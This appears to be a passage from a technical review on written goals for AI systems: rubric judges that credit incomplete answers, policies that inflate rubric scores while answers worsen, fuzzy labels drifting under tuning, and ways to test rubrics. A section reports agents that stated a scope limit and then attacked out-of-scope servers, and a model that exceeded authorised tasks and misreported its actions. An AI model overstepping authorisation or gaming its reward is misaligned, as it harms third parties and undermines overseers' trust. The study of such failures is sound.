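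Most failures in the first group involved two requirements joined by "and". A few involved lists, as when a criterion required three explained items and the judge passed an answer with fewer. The second group includes advice without the required reason and claims that the judge inferred from context. In the third group, the judge usually checked only whether the answer was on the right topic.

These mistakes happened even though every judge had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of it. The one exception was that a single example was enough if the criterion introduced its examples with "such as", "for example" or "including". An answer that mentions only LED bulbs would therefore meet the criterion "Mentions ways to save electricity, such as turning down the thermostat and using LED bulbs". A rubric writer who wanted both would have to leave out "such as", which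 few people would guess.

A compound criterion also leaves the judge to combine its parts by a rule the designer can't see. The designer may require answers to pass every essential criterion before scores are averaged, but this doesn't help if the judge passes answers that meet only half of one. Splitting the criterion in two gives the judge easier questions, but the designer's formula then has to require both parts, because a plain weighted sum would give half the credit to an answer that contains only half the advice.

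The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each of the three groups made up nearly the same share of the errors for both judges. The shares also hardly changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. They may be right, but they compared only two training judges, both made by OpenAI, and used the same pair of models to describe and sort all the cases. A judge from another company might make these errors in different proportions.

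### The self-internalization gap

Measuring the exploitation rate takes a lot of compute, because three leading models have to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which takes less compute because it needs no judge.

In training, the policy sees only the question, and the judge alone sees the rubric. For the test, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same answer when it sees only the question:

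$$
\Delta=\text{average of}\;\bigl[\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{question and rubric})\bigr]
$$

Here $\ell$ is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). If $\ell$ is −1.5 without the rubric and −1.2 with it, the gap is −0.3. Since $e^{-0.3}$ is about 0.74, each token is typically 74 per cent as probable without the rubric as with it. On average the gap can't be above zero. As it approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

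The comparison makes sense only if the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric, and it did. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. Training on the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, so any narrowing of the gap wasn't due to those answers getting worse.

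In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel score's best point in every run. Someone who watched only the weak judge's score would have had no reason to stop training. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, since answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stalled. In medicine, they became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one.

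The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric. It can miss something the rubric omits, because answers written with the rubric in view may omit it too. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until training ended, which looks like steady success.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues took the final policy from that run and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. When the panel members marked the answers against the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

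| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the policy trained with the weak judge scored 2.26 points lower overall than the untrained model, and the policy trained with the strong judge scored about 1 point lower. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even the strong-judge science policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

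The likely cause is what the rubrics asked for. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent:

| What the criteria ask for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
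|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Freedom from false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way in which it could be misleading or bloated. The largest gain was on disclaimers such as "consult a healthcare provider", which a policy can attach to almost anything. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For any given question, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but not a higher *proportion* of false claims. The trained policy apparently made mistakes at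 about the same rate but said more.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Nobody changed the balance of criteria to test the effect. Length may be more a symptom than a cause, because halving the length limit did little to improve appropriateness in the ProRubric experiment.

The comparison without the rubric also used written criteria. Its instructions listed the first five qualities in the table of ratings, and judges were to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but it means the study compared one set of written standards with another. A doctor who wanted an exhaustive list might not mind the drop in conciseness but would mind the drop in factual correctness.

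HealthBench's criteria are less lopsided, with 76.1 per cent of the weight on content and 22.5 per cent on errors and unwanted material. On its questions, the same policy lost only 0.24 points overall in ratings without a rubric. Among questions with clear winners, it won with the rubric but lost without it on 33 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the original questions. This fits the explanation, but the questions differed as well as the criteria.

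### Vague words or missing ones?

Shan and Shao, in their August 2026 survey, have a name for such failures. *Linguistic reward hacking* occurs when a policy exploits gaps in the meaning of criteria written in natural language, so that its answers satisfy the literal wording and violate the intended meaning. They describe three kinds:

- padding an answer to look complete
- satisfying one criterion at another's expense, as when a policy refuses reasonable requests in order to be safe
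- repeating the rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing anything about it

They trace all three to ambiguous or underspecified criteria and present the concept as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

Shan and Shao use the Scale AI results as case studies, but only half of those results fit the definition. The strong-judge policy fits because it met more of the criteria as written while its answers got worse. Most of the 53,447 undeserved credits don't fit, because they came from the judge's mistakes. For example, an answer that tells the customer to phone but not to leave the house fails the wording as well as the meaning, yet the judge gave it credit. The gas company could deal with such mistakes by paying for a better judge, but it would have to rewrite the rubric to deal with a policy that meets more of the criteria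 and gives worse answers.

Vagueness contributes less to either problem than one might expect. An answer with two items clearly fails a demand for three. "Explains why" is vaguer, since people can disagree about how explicit an explanation has to be, and they can also disagree about whether two statements make the same point. But a case entered the collection only if all three panel members rejected the credit, which should filter most borderline answers out of the study's main measure. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how much reward a policy can collect from answers that are borderline on a word like "clear".

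The strong-judge medical policy gives more direct evidence. The vaguest criteria in its rubric are probably those on style and communication, such as using language a layperson can understand. Multiplying each group's weight by its improvement gives about 0.6 points for style, out of a total gain of 13.5, and about 12 for specific statements, lists and disclaimers. The policy raised its score mainly on specific, checkable items, and its answers got worse in ways that the rubric mostly omitted.

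Fuzzy degrees would help with only one of these faults. If the judge could give 0.5 for half of a compound criterion, the incomplete answer would at least score lower than the complete one. But no membership function can represent a requirement that nobody wrote down. The obvious remedy for the long answers is to add "be concise", and "concise" is vaguer than most words already in the rubric. A company that avoids vague words because they are hard to score may leave out the qualities that only such words describe.

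### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

The Scale AI policies never saw their rubrics in training and learned their habits from rewards alone, so they can't have read a criterion and disregarded it. An AI agent that receives its instructions in words, by contrast, can state a limit correctly and then cross it. Carlsmith's warning that a system may understand a goal and not pursue it applies to this failure, and reports from August and September 2026 describe several examples.

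In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on computer-hacking tasks, each with an assigned target. Hundreds of the agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that the agents' written reasoning often described their actions as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, but METR concluded that such concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

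That finding rests on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the report, and one of its researchers worked on the investigation. The report warns that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The model doing the analysis was also one of those involved in the incident. The quotations are good evidence that an agent can state a limit and exceed it, but the scans give only a rough idea of how often this happened.

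The second case concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. The public evidence is limited. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name.

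Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated hacking exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Under the instructions for some exercises, anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation.

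The instruction "Anything not listed is out of scope" sets a clear boundary, so a better membership curve for its words would not have helped. The excuse that nobody had forbidden the action directly contradicts that instruction.

None of this shows that rubrics caused the behaviour. The reports on Astra don't specify the rewards OpenAI used in training, and the Hugging Face investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In the hacking tasks, agents had to retrieve a specific piece of data, which a program can check, so their main goal was far more definite than "clear" or "helpful". The cases therefore aren't evidence that goals in words are more dangerous than numerical ones, or that a fuzzy goal would have kept the agents within bounds.

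Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing its work, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. If a developer scored task completion and staying in scope in a weighted sum, a finished task could make up for an unauthorised step. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did anything like this.

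## Whether the words keep their meaning when the goal is tuned

In the rubric experiments, the goal stayed fixed while the policy changed. Engineers also tune the goal itself, adjusting a curve, a prompt or a rubric until some measure of performance improves. A score can then rise without any improvement in what the system does, because engineers have changed the goal to fit what it already does.

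Suppose an engineer shifts the whole curve for "comfortably warm" down by 3 °C, so that it reaches 1 at 17 °C instead of 20. With the minimum for "and", two of the settings for a winter day score as follows:

| Setting | Original curve | Shifted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C, 14 kWh | **0.67** | 0.80 |
| 18 °C, 10 kWh | 0.33 | **1** |

The controller used to choose 19 °C and report 0.67. Now it chooses 18 °C and reports a perfect 1, although 18 °C scores only half as high as 19 °C on the household's own curve. The display still reads "comfortably warm". The controller has lost semantic interpretability, the property that a label matches what its users mean by the word.

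### How fitting moves a curve

Four temperatures define the original curve: 17, 20, 23 and 26 °C. A tuning program tries small changes to these numbers and keeps the changes that reduce some error, such as the gap between the household's bill and a target. The error doesn't depend on how people use the word "warm", so tuning can move the curve to temperatures that people wouldn't call warm. If the curves for "cool" and "warm" both move towards the temperatures that are most common in the data, they may end up nearly identical while the rules still treat them as different words.

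A simple measure of drift divides the area that the old and new curves share by the area they cover together. Each curve for "comfortably warm" has an area of 6. After the 3 °C shift they share an area of 3 and together cover 9, so

$$
\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{shared area}}{\text{combined area}}=\frac{3}{9}=0.33
$$

A low similarity is a good reason to look at the curve, but it doesn't measure how much harm the change will do. Suppose the engineer stretches the cold side of the curve down by 3 °C and leaves the warm side alone. The old curve lies entirely inside the new one, so the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. That is twice the similarity in the previous case, but 18 °C on 10 kWh again scores 1, so the household gets the same chilly room.

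The engineer's choice of comparison curve also matters. If the curve moves by half a degree every winter, each year's version has a similarity of 0.85 to the previous year's, which looks harmless. But after six winters, its similarity to the original is 0.33.

### What people expect of a set of labels

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, found that most researchers measured interpretability by counting things such as rules, conditions and labels. These counts measure how much there is to read, but "warm" can still mean freezing in a system with three short rules. Measures of meaning also existed, but none was widely accepted.

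Gacto and colleagues list several requirements for a set of labels on one scale. *Coverage* means every value belongs to at least one label to some degree. *Distinguishability* means each label has its own clear meaning and a curve that is easy to tell from the others. They also ask that each curve reach 1 somewhere, and that the degrees at any value add up to about 1.

In *A Formal Model of Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, Bodenhofer and Bauer derive requirements like these from how people use the words. They call a set of labels interpretable if every relationship that people take for granted between the words also holds between the fuzzy sets. For example, someone who knows nothing about the numbers still expects "small" to come before "medium", and "medium" before "large".

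To compare whole curves, they first construct "at least medium" and "at most medium". The degree of "at least medium" at a value $x$ is the highest degree that "medium" reaches anywhere up to $x$, so it never falls as $x$ increases. The degree of "at most medium" is the highest that "medium" reaches from $x$ upward, so it never rises. "Medium" then comes before "large" if, at every value, the degree of "at least medium" is no lower than that of "at least large", and the degree of "at most large" is no lower than that of "at most medium".

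Order alone is a weak requirement, because all three words could have the same curve without breaking it. Bodenhofer and Bauer therefore add other expectations. For example, nothing should be both small and at least medium, and "small or medium" should mean the same as "at most medium". They use the Łukasiewicz rule for "and", and for "or" they add the degrees and stop at 1. If each curve reaches 1 somewhere, they prove that all the expectations hold exactly when three conditions are met:

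- the curves are in the right order
- no curve falls and then rises again
- the three degrees add up to 1 at every value

The heating labels satisfy these conditions if "cold" falls from 1 to 0 between 17 and 20 °C, "hot" rises from 0 to 1 between 23 and 26 °C, and "comfortably warm" lies in between. If a tuning program then moves only the "comfortably warm" curve down by 3 °C, a room at 17 °C is both fully cold and fully comfortably warm, and a room at 23 °C is not cold, warm or hot to any degree. Both faults break the third condition.

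Bodenhofer and Bauer also show how to prevent such faults during tuning. Defining three curves separately, with four corners each, takes twelve numbers. An interpretable set of three takes only four, here 17, 20, 23 and 26, plus a shape for the slopes between them. A program that adjusts these four numbers and keeps them in order can't break the conditions.

It can still move all four down by 3 °C. "Cold" then ends at 17 °C, "comfortably warm" fully covers 17 to 20 °C, and "hot" starts at 20 °C. The household is as cold as it was when only one curve moved, yet every condition holds, because the conditions govern how the words relate to one another and not where they sit on the temperature scale.

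Requiring degrees to add up to 1 may also be too strict for words as people use them. If 70 per cent of residents call 19 °C comfortably warm and 50 per cent call it cool, the shares add up to 1.2 because some residents think both words fit. Forcing the total to 1 makes the vocabulary tidier but discards part of what the residents said.

### Comparing the labels with their users' meaning

If the words behave logically, a program can simplify rules as text without looking at the curves. Bodenhofer and Bauer's example is replacing "small or medium" with "at most medium". Corrado Mencar and colleagues used the same idea to test whether a rule base matches its users' understanding, a property they call cointension. They simplified the rules by ordinary logic and checked whether the system performed about as well as before.

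Suppose the heating controller has the rules *if the room is cold and electricity is cheap, heat* and *if the room is cold and electricity is expensive, heat*. A reader would conclude that the controller heats whenever the room is cold. But if tuning has left a range of prices that is neither cheap nor expensive, the original rules leave the heater off in that range, while the simplified rule turns it on. This difference shows that the labels don't follow the logic a reader would apply to them. Comparing the original and simplified rules wouldn't detect labels that had all shifted along the scale together, because both sets of rules would use the same shifted curves.

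To detect that kind of drift, an engineer needs a record of where the curves used to be. Gacto and colleagues recommend *relative* measures for this purpose, which compare tuned curves with versions that people had already accepted. Their own index, GM3M, is the geometric mean of three measures:

$$
\text{GM3M}=\sqrt[3]{\delta\,\gamma\,\rho}
$$

The first measure, $\delta$, falls as the centres of the curves move. The second, $\gamma$, compares the proportions of each curve's left and right sides before and after tuning, and the third, $\rho$, compares areas. All three run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The original index applied only to triangular curves. Galende, Gacto and colleagues extended it to other shapes in 2014, and give the formula for the original $\delta$:

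$$
\delta=1-\max_j\frac{|b_j-b'_j|}{I_j}
$$

Here $b_j$ and $b'_j$ are the old and new centres of curve $j$, and $I_j$ is the furthest the engineer allows its centre to move. Because the formula takes the maximum, the most displaced word determines $\delta$, even if the others stayed in place. If a triangular curve for "warm" moves by 3 °C when the limit is 4 °C, $\delta$ is 0.25, and GM3M can't exceed 0.63 even if the other two measures are perfect.

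But if the engineer had allowed a movement of 12 °C, the same shift would give a $\delta$ of 0.75 and a GM3M of up to 0.91. The index measures drift relative to the permitted range, so setting a wider range raises the score for the same shift. It also assumes that the first curve was correct. If the engineer guessed that curve without asking the residents, a high GM3M shows only that the tuned curve is still close to the guess.

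### A language model that keeps its words in order

In *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) built the order of the labels into a language model. The model reads a sentence such as "___ of the 20 students passed, specifically 15 out of 20" and chooses among eight expressions, from "none" to "all". Ordinary fine-tuning treats these as eight unrelated answers, so the model can sometimes choose a lower expression for a higher proportion.

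The new layer produces a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the proportion the sentence describes. Each expression has a bell-shaped membership curve with a centre on the same scale, and the layer picks the expression whose centre is nearest. It calculates each centre by adding a positive step to the previous one, so training can move the centres but can't change their order. As the number rises, the chosen expression can stay the same or move up the scale, but never down. An ordinary classifier runs alongside the layer, and a developer can use either output.

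The layer can also handle nested phrases without any training on them. If the centre of "most" is 0.78, the layer multiplies the starting proportion by 0.78 for each "most", then looks up the word for the result. With a starting proportion of 0.8, "most of most of the students" comes to $0.78\times0.78\times0.8=0.49$, which the layer would label a "moderate amount".

On a test of 200 pairs of natural sentences, the layer put the words in a consistent order 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.9 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The words themselves moved, though. The centres started at values based on human judgements, and after training on a 7-billion-parameter and a 72-billion-parameter model, the first run of each had these centres:

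| | Tiny amount | Few | Small amount | Some | Moderate amount | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 7-billion model | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 72-billion model | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

In the larger model, five expressions fall in the bottom tenth of the scale, in perfect order. The boundary between "moderate amount" and "most" is halfway between their centres, at about 0.33, so the layer would apply "most" if 35 out of 100 students passed. Across the three runs with this model, the boundary ranged from 0.27 to 0.42, so half the students would count as "most" in every run.

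Zhang and Alanwar blame the larger model's 4-bit storage, which keeps numbers so coarsely that small steps between centres may have become indistinguishable. They didn't run an experiment to confirm this. They also point out that the guarantee depends only on the order of the centres. However, the word the layer picks depends on where the centres are. The smaller model didn't have this storage problem, yet its "few" still moved from 18 to about 9 per cent.

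They tried once to limit drift by adding a penalty for moving centres away from their starting values. The average score on nested phrases fell from 30.2 to 27.9 per cent, though three runs improved and three got worse. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because the test counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's own centres. A model in which "moderate amount" means 10 per cent can still score perfectly, and bringing the phrase back towards its ordinary meaning does not in itself raise the score.

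### A reward that a flat curve would satisfy

Ishihara (2026), in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, constrains the words differently. In his simulation, a car follows another along a straight road and has to settle at a requested distance behind it. The controller uses four active rules:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Long gap** | Do nothing | Accelerate hard |
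| **Short gap** | Brake hard | Do nothing |

All the rules use the same curve for a given word. Without this constraint, a tuning program could make "long" mean 40 metres in one rule and 90 in another, and nobody could understand the table by reading it. Galende and colleagues use the term *scatter-based* for systems whose fuzzy sets have no agreed meaning. Ishihara's curve for "long" also takes the requested distance as an input, so a 60-metre gap can be long when the driver wants 10 metres and short when the driver wants 90, much as Novák's contexts allow.

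Nobody writes the reward by hand. Ishihara drove the simulated car himself to produce one successful demonstration for each of 580 training problems, and the system learns a reward from these. For each word, part of the reward depends on how closely the car's situation matches the demonstration at the same moment:

$$
f=\ln\bigl(1-|\text{degree in the demonstration}-\text{degree for the car}|\bigr)
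$$

If the gap is "long" to degree 0.7 in the demonstration and 0.2 for the car, $f$ is $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. A perfect match gives 0, the highest value. The curves that guide the car therefore also help to score it, and training adjusts them.

This means training can raise the reward without improving the driving. If the curve for "long" becomes flat, so that every gap is long to degree 0.5, the car matches the demonstration perfectly wherever it goes. To prevent this, Ishihara combined two adjustments in every training step. One changes the curves to increase the policy's reward, which could flatten them. The other changes the curves to make the car's situations look as different as possible from the demonstrated ones, which counteracts the flattening.

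The car succeeded on an average of 98.1 per cent of the training problems, compared with 98.3 per cent for an earlier version with a hand-made reward. On 722 new problems, which included none of the most dangerous approach speeds, it succeeded every time, while the earlier version averaged 99.4 per cent. A more conventional design, with separate networks for the reward and the policy, succeeded on 72.1 per cent of the training problems and took about fifteen times as many rounds.

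A curve that isn't flat can still be in the wrong place, because the training formulas don't set where "long" begins. They are based on the assumption that "long" rises with distance and "short" falls, which fits ordinary usage. Ishihara reports how well the car drove, but not the shapes of the learned curves or what drivers thought of them. The results show that shared words can support good driving, but not whether the words still mean what drivers would expect.

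### Does keeping the meaning cost accuracy?

Many researchers on fuzzy systems assume that keeping the words interpretable makes a system less accurate. Gacto and colleagues call interpretability and accuracy contradictory requirements, and Galende and colleagues trace the conflict back to Zadeh. One version of the claim is certainly true, because the best fit to the training data among curves that satisfy some constraint can't be better than the best fit among all curves. But this doesn't determine how well the system will do on new data, or how well a real program will search.

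Bodenhofer and Bauer accept that constraints make tuning harder for many algorithms, but they argue that the loss of accuracy need not be severe, and cite several studies in which tuned systems stayed both accurate and interpretable. With four numbers to tune instead of twelve, the program also has much less to search.

The language-model experiments support both sides. Zhang and Alanwar report that adding their layer changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.9 percentage points across six models, and none of the changes were statistically significant. However, the better ordering comes from the layer's output, while the accuracy comes from the ordinary classifier, which still puts 10.8 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. When the 7-billion-parameter model used only the ordered layer to classify, it scored 46.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

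But the same layer with no constraint on order scored only 38.8 per cent. With 16 training examples, the ordered layer got 21.1 per cent right and ordinary fine-tuning got 4.6 per cent. Guessing would get 12.5 per cent. In rating film reviews from very negative to very positive, the ordered layer beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. A constraint seems to help when it is true of the task and there is little training data. It reduces accuracy when the answer depends on something a single number leaves out.

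Keeping the words in order is a weaker constraint than keeping them in place. Zhang and Alanwar also trained a version with its centres frozen near the human values, which allows a comparison of accuracy with meaning:

| | Frozen centres | Tuned centres |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ordinary classifier | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Nested phrases, with the true proportion supplied | 94.3% | 50.5% |

The second row counts an answer as correct if it follows from the human-based centres. The frozen version does well almost automatically, because its centres nearly match the ones that produced the answers. The tuned version's result is more informative. Its centres moved by only about 0.05 on average, but the layer disagreed with the human-based answer about half the time. When several words fit into a narrow range, drift that looks small on a graph can change many decisions.

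When the model had to work out the proportion from the text itself, the results were closer. The tuned version led by 31.5 to 27.8 per cent on invented sentences, but the frozen version led by 36.4 to 32.8 per cent on 249 real ones. These experiments therefore give no general reason to let tuning change what the words mean.

A model of an oil well is accurate if it predicts the well's production, whatever its labels mean. But when "comfortably warm" is part of a goal, its curve is accurate only if it matches the household's comfort. An engineer who moves the curve to reduce the bill has changed the goal. There may be good reasons to do so, but the engineer shouldn't call the change a gain in accuracy.

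### Tuned prompts and rubrics

A developer can also tune the instructions given to a language model. Before a model processes a word, it turns the word into a list of numbers, and a training program can adjust such numbers directly until the model does a task well. The result is a learned prompt that doesn't consist of words. To interpret these prompts, researchers have sometimes replaced each list of numbers with the word whose own list is closest.

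Khashabi, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that this reading can be worthless. They found learned prompts that did a task within about 2 per cent of the best result while their nearest words spelled out an arbitrary text, even one describing a different or contradictory task. The readable text did not match the instruction that the model followed, just as the label "comfortably warm" can fail to match its curve.

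Newer methods avoid this by keeping the prompt in ordinary language throughout. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues have a language model read records of failed attempts, explain what went wrong, and rewrite the prompt. The program keeps versions that score well. Anyone can read the result, which is an improvement, but the program still selects each sentence for its effect on the score.

Suppose the gas company tunes its judge's instructions until the verdicts match its staff's labels on 200 answers. Tuning might change "puts the urgent advice first" to "opens with a command". Both versions could give the same verdicts on all 200 answers if the ones staff labelled good happened to begin with "Leave the house now". But they would disagree about an answer that begins "There may be a gas leak, so please leave the house now", which is just as urgent. The new instruction is still easy to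 understand, but it no longer describes the company's goal.

Rubrics can also change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference model and uses the differences to write new criteria. These can catch faults that nobody expected when writing the original rubric. A criterion can be made more exact without losing meaning when a question has one right answer, as in Shan and Shao's mathematical example. But changing "be reassuring" to "tells the customer that they are safe" would lose much of the original meaning, because the new criterion would reward falsely telling a customer with a gas leak that they are safe.

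A changing rubric also makes progress hard to measure. If the policy's average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while half the criteria change, the answers may have improved, or the new criteria may be easier. The company can only tell which by scoring the old and new answers on the same rubric.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A word can also lose its meaning while its wording and average score stay the same. Some networks first score named concepts and then make a decision from those scores alone, so that people can see the reasons for it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark, Lage and colleagues found that the scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named after, which researchers call leakage, and that the obvious remedies only partly worked.

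Suppose the gas company trains a network to score how urgent a message is, then uses the score to decide whether to send an engineer. Visits are more useful in old buildings, so the network might learn to give urgent messages 0.81 if they come from old buildings and 0.79 if they don't. Staff would read both scores as "urgent", but the next stage would use the difference to send engineers to old buildings. Converting the scores to yes or no would remove this particular signal, because both messages would get a "yes".

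Graded scores can carry extra information in their decimals, a disadvantage that yes-or-no verdicts mostly lack. A fixed curve that turns a thermometer reading into a score avoids this risk, because the score depends only on the temperature. The risk arises when a network produces the score and is rewarded in training for what happens later.

One way to look for leakage is to replace the network's score for a concept with the concept's true value. If later decisions get worse, the score was probably carrying extra information. Zhang and Alanwar made this kind of replacement on 40 sentences that expressed proportions in phrases such as "vast majority". Their layer chose the right word 15.8 per cent of the time when working from the text, barely better than chance, and 73.3 per cent of the time when given the true proportion. This is the opposite of leakage, because the score carried less information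 about the proportion than it was supposed to.

Their training runs show how such a number can lose its meaning. Training adjusted the number to reduce two errors at once, its distance from the true proportion and the layer's mistakes in choosing a word. Low proportions were so common in the data that, in runs with 128 or 256 examples, the second error pushed the number to almost 0 for every sentence, and the layer answered "none" to everything. The same thing happened in 6 of 21 runs on the full data. Zhang and Alanwar fixed this by using only the distance from the true proportion to adjust the number. The gas company could similarly train its urgency score only on people's judgements of urgency, and not let later decisions about engineers change it.

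## Testing and repairing a verbal goal

Suppose the gas company wants to add a criterion to its rubric: *the urgent referral is stated clearly*. Someone has to approve it before training starts, when the wording probably looks fine to everybody. The approver could ask for six things:

1. Several people score the same answers without conferring.
2. Someone edits the answers to find out which changes gain or lose credit.
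3. The developers hold back part of the rubric at each training step.
4. A judge that plays no part in training scores the policy's answers at intervals.
5. The developers decide in advance what result would make them stop.
6. After training, people review the wording against what the policy now writes.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. The evidence for its parts ranges from dozens of training runs to little more than common sense.

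### Four answers to one message

A customer smells gas in the kitchen and also asks about the heating bill. The approver writes four answers and collects scores from three readers and the company's judge. All the scores here are invented:

| Answer | What it says about the gas | Readers, first wording | Judge, first wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Opens with "Leave the house now and phone the emergency line from outside" | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
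| Buried | The same sentence, after four paragraphs on the bill | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Implied | "A smell of gas calls for an urgent referral to our emergency team" | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Omitted | "Your safety is our first concern" | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readers split over the buried answer because "clearly" could describe the sentence or its position. An average of 0.5 would have hidden this, so the approver should ask the readers for their reasons. The judge's mistake on the implied answer is understandable. The answer clearly states that a referral is urgent, but it doesn't tell the customer to do anything.

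The company then revises the criterion:

*Before turning to any other subject, the answer tells the customer to leave the house and to phone the emergency line from outside. Give 1 if it does, 0.5 if both instructions come later, and 0 if either is missing or the customer has to infer it.*

The revision changes what the policy learns. If these four answers formed a training group and the judge's first scores were the only reward, the good, buried and implied answers would each get an $A_i$ of +0.58, so training would reinforce the implied answer as strongly as the good one. Under the revised wording, the values are +1.51 for the good answer, +0.30 for the buried one and −0.90 for the other two.

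The 0.5 is also a choice. It rewards a policy that omits the referral for starting to include it, but a company that considers a buried warning useless might prefer 0.

The evidence for using several readers is indirect and comes mainly from how often language-model judges disagree with one another and with people. For example, Shan and Shao cite a kappa of about 0.3 for the consistency of language-model judges across languages. A company whose customers write in several languages therefore needs readers for each language.

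### Edit the answers

Deleting the referral from the good answer is a quick test of the criterion. If the judge still gives credit, the credit didn't depend on the referral.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, ran this test on 1,000 answers from training. For each answer, a language model deleted everything needed to meet one criterion and left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When only generic statements were deleted, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent respectively. Removing the required content therefore affected the judges' decisions, but surprisingly little. Some edits may have left traces of that content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

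One of Fan and Yoon's examples resembles the implied answer. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

An approver can also test a rubric by writing a bad answer that should meet its criteria. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated this test and ran it before any training. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only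 for "Paris", so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

To measure the quality of a rubric, the researchers counted how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score:

| How the system made the rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.11% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects | 71.69% |
| Revised after a model wrote passing answers with no deliberate defect | 72.80% |
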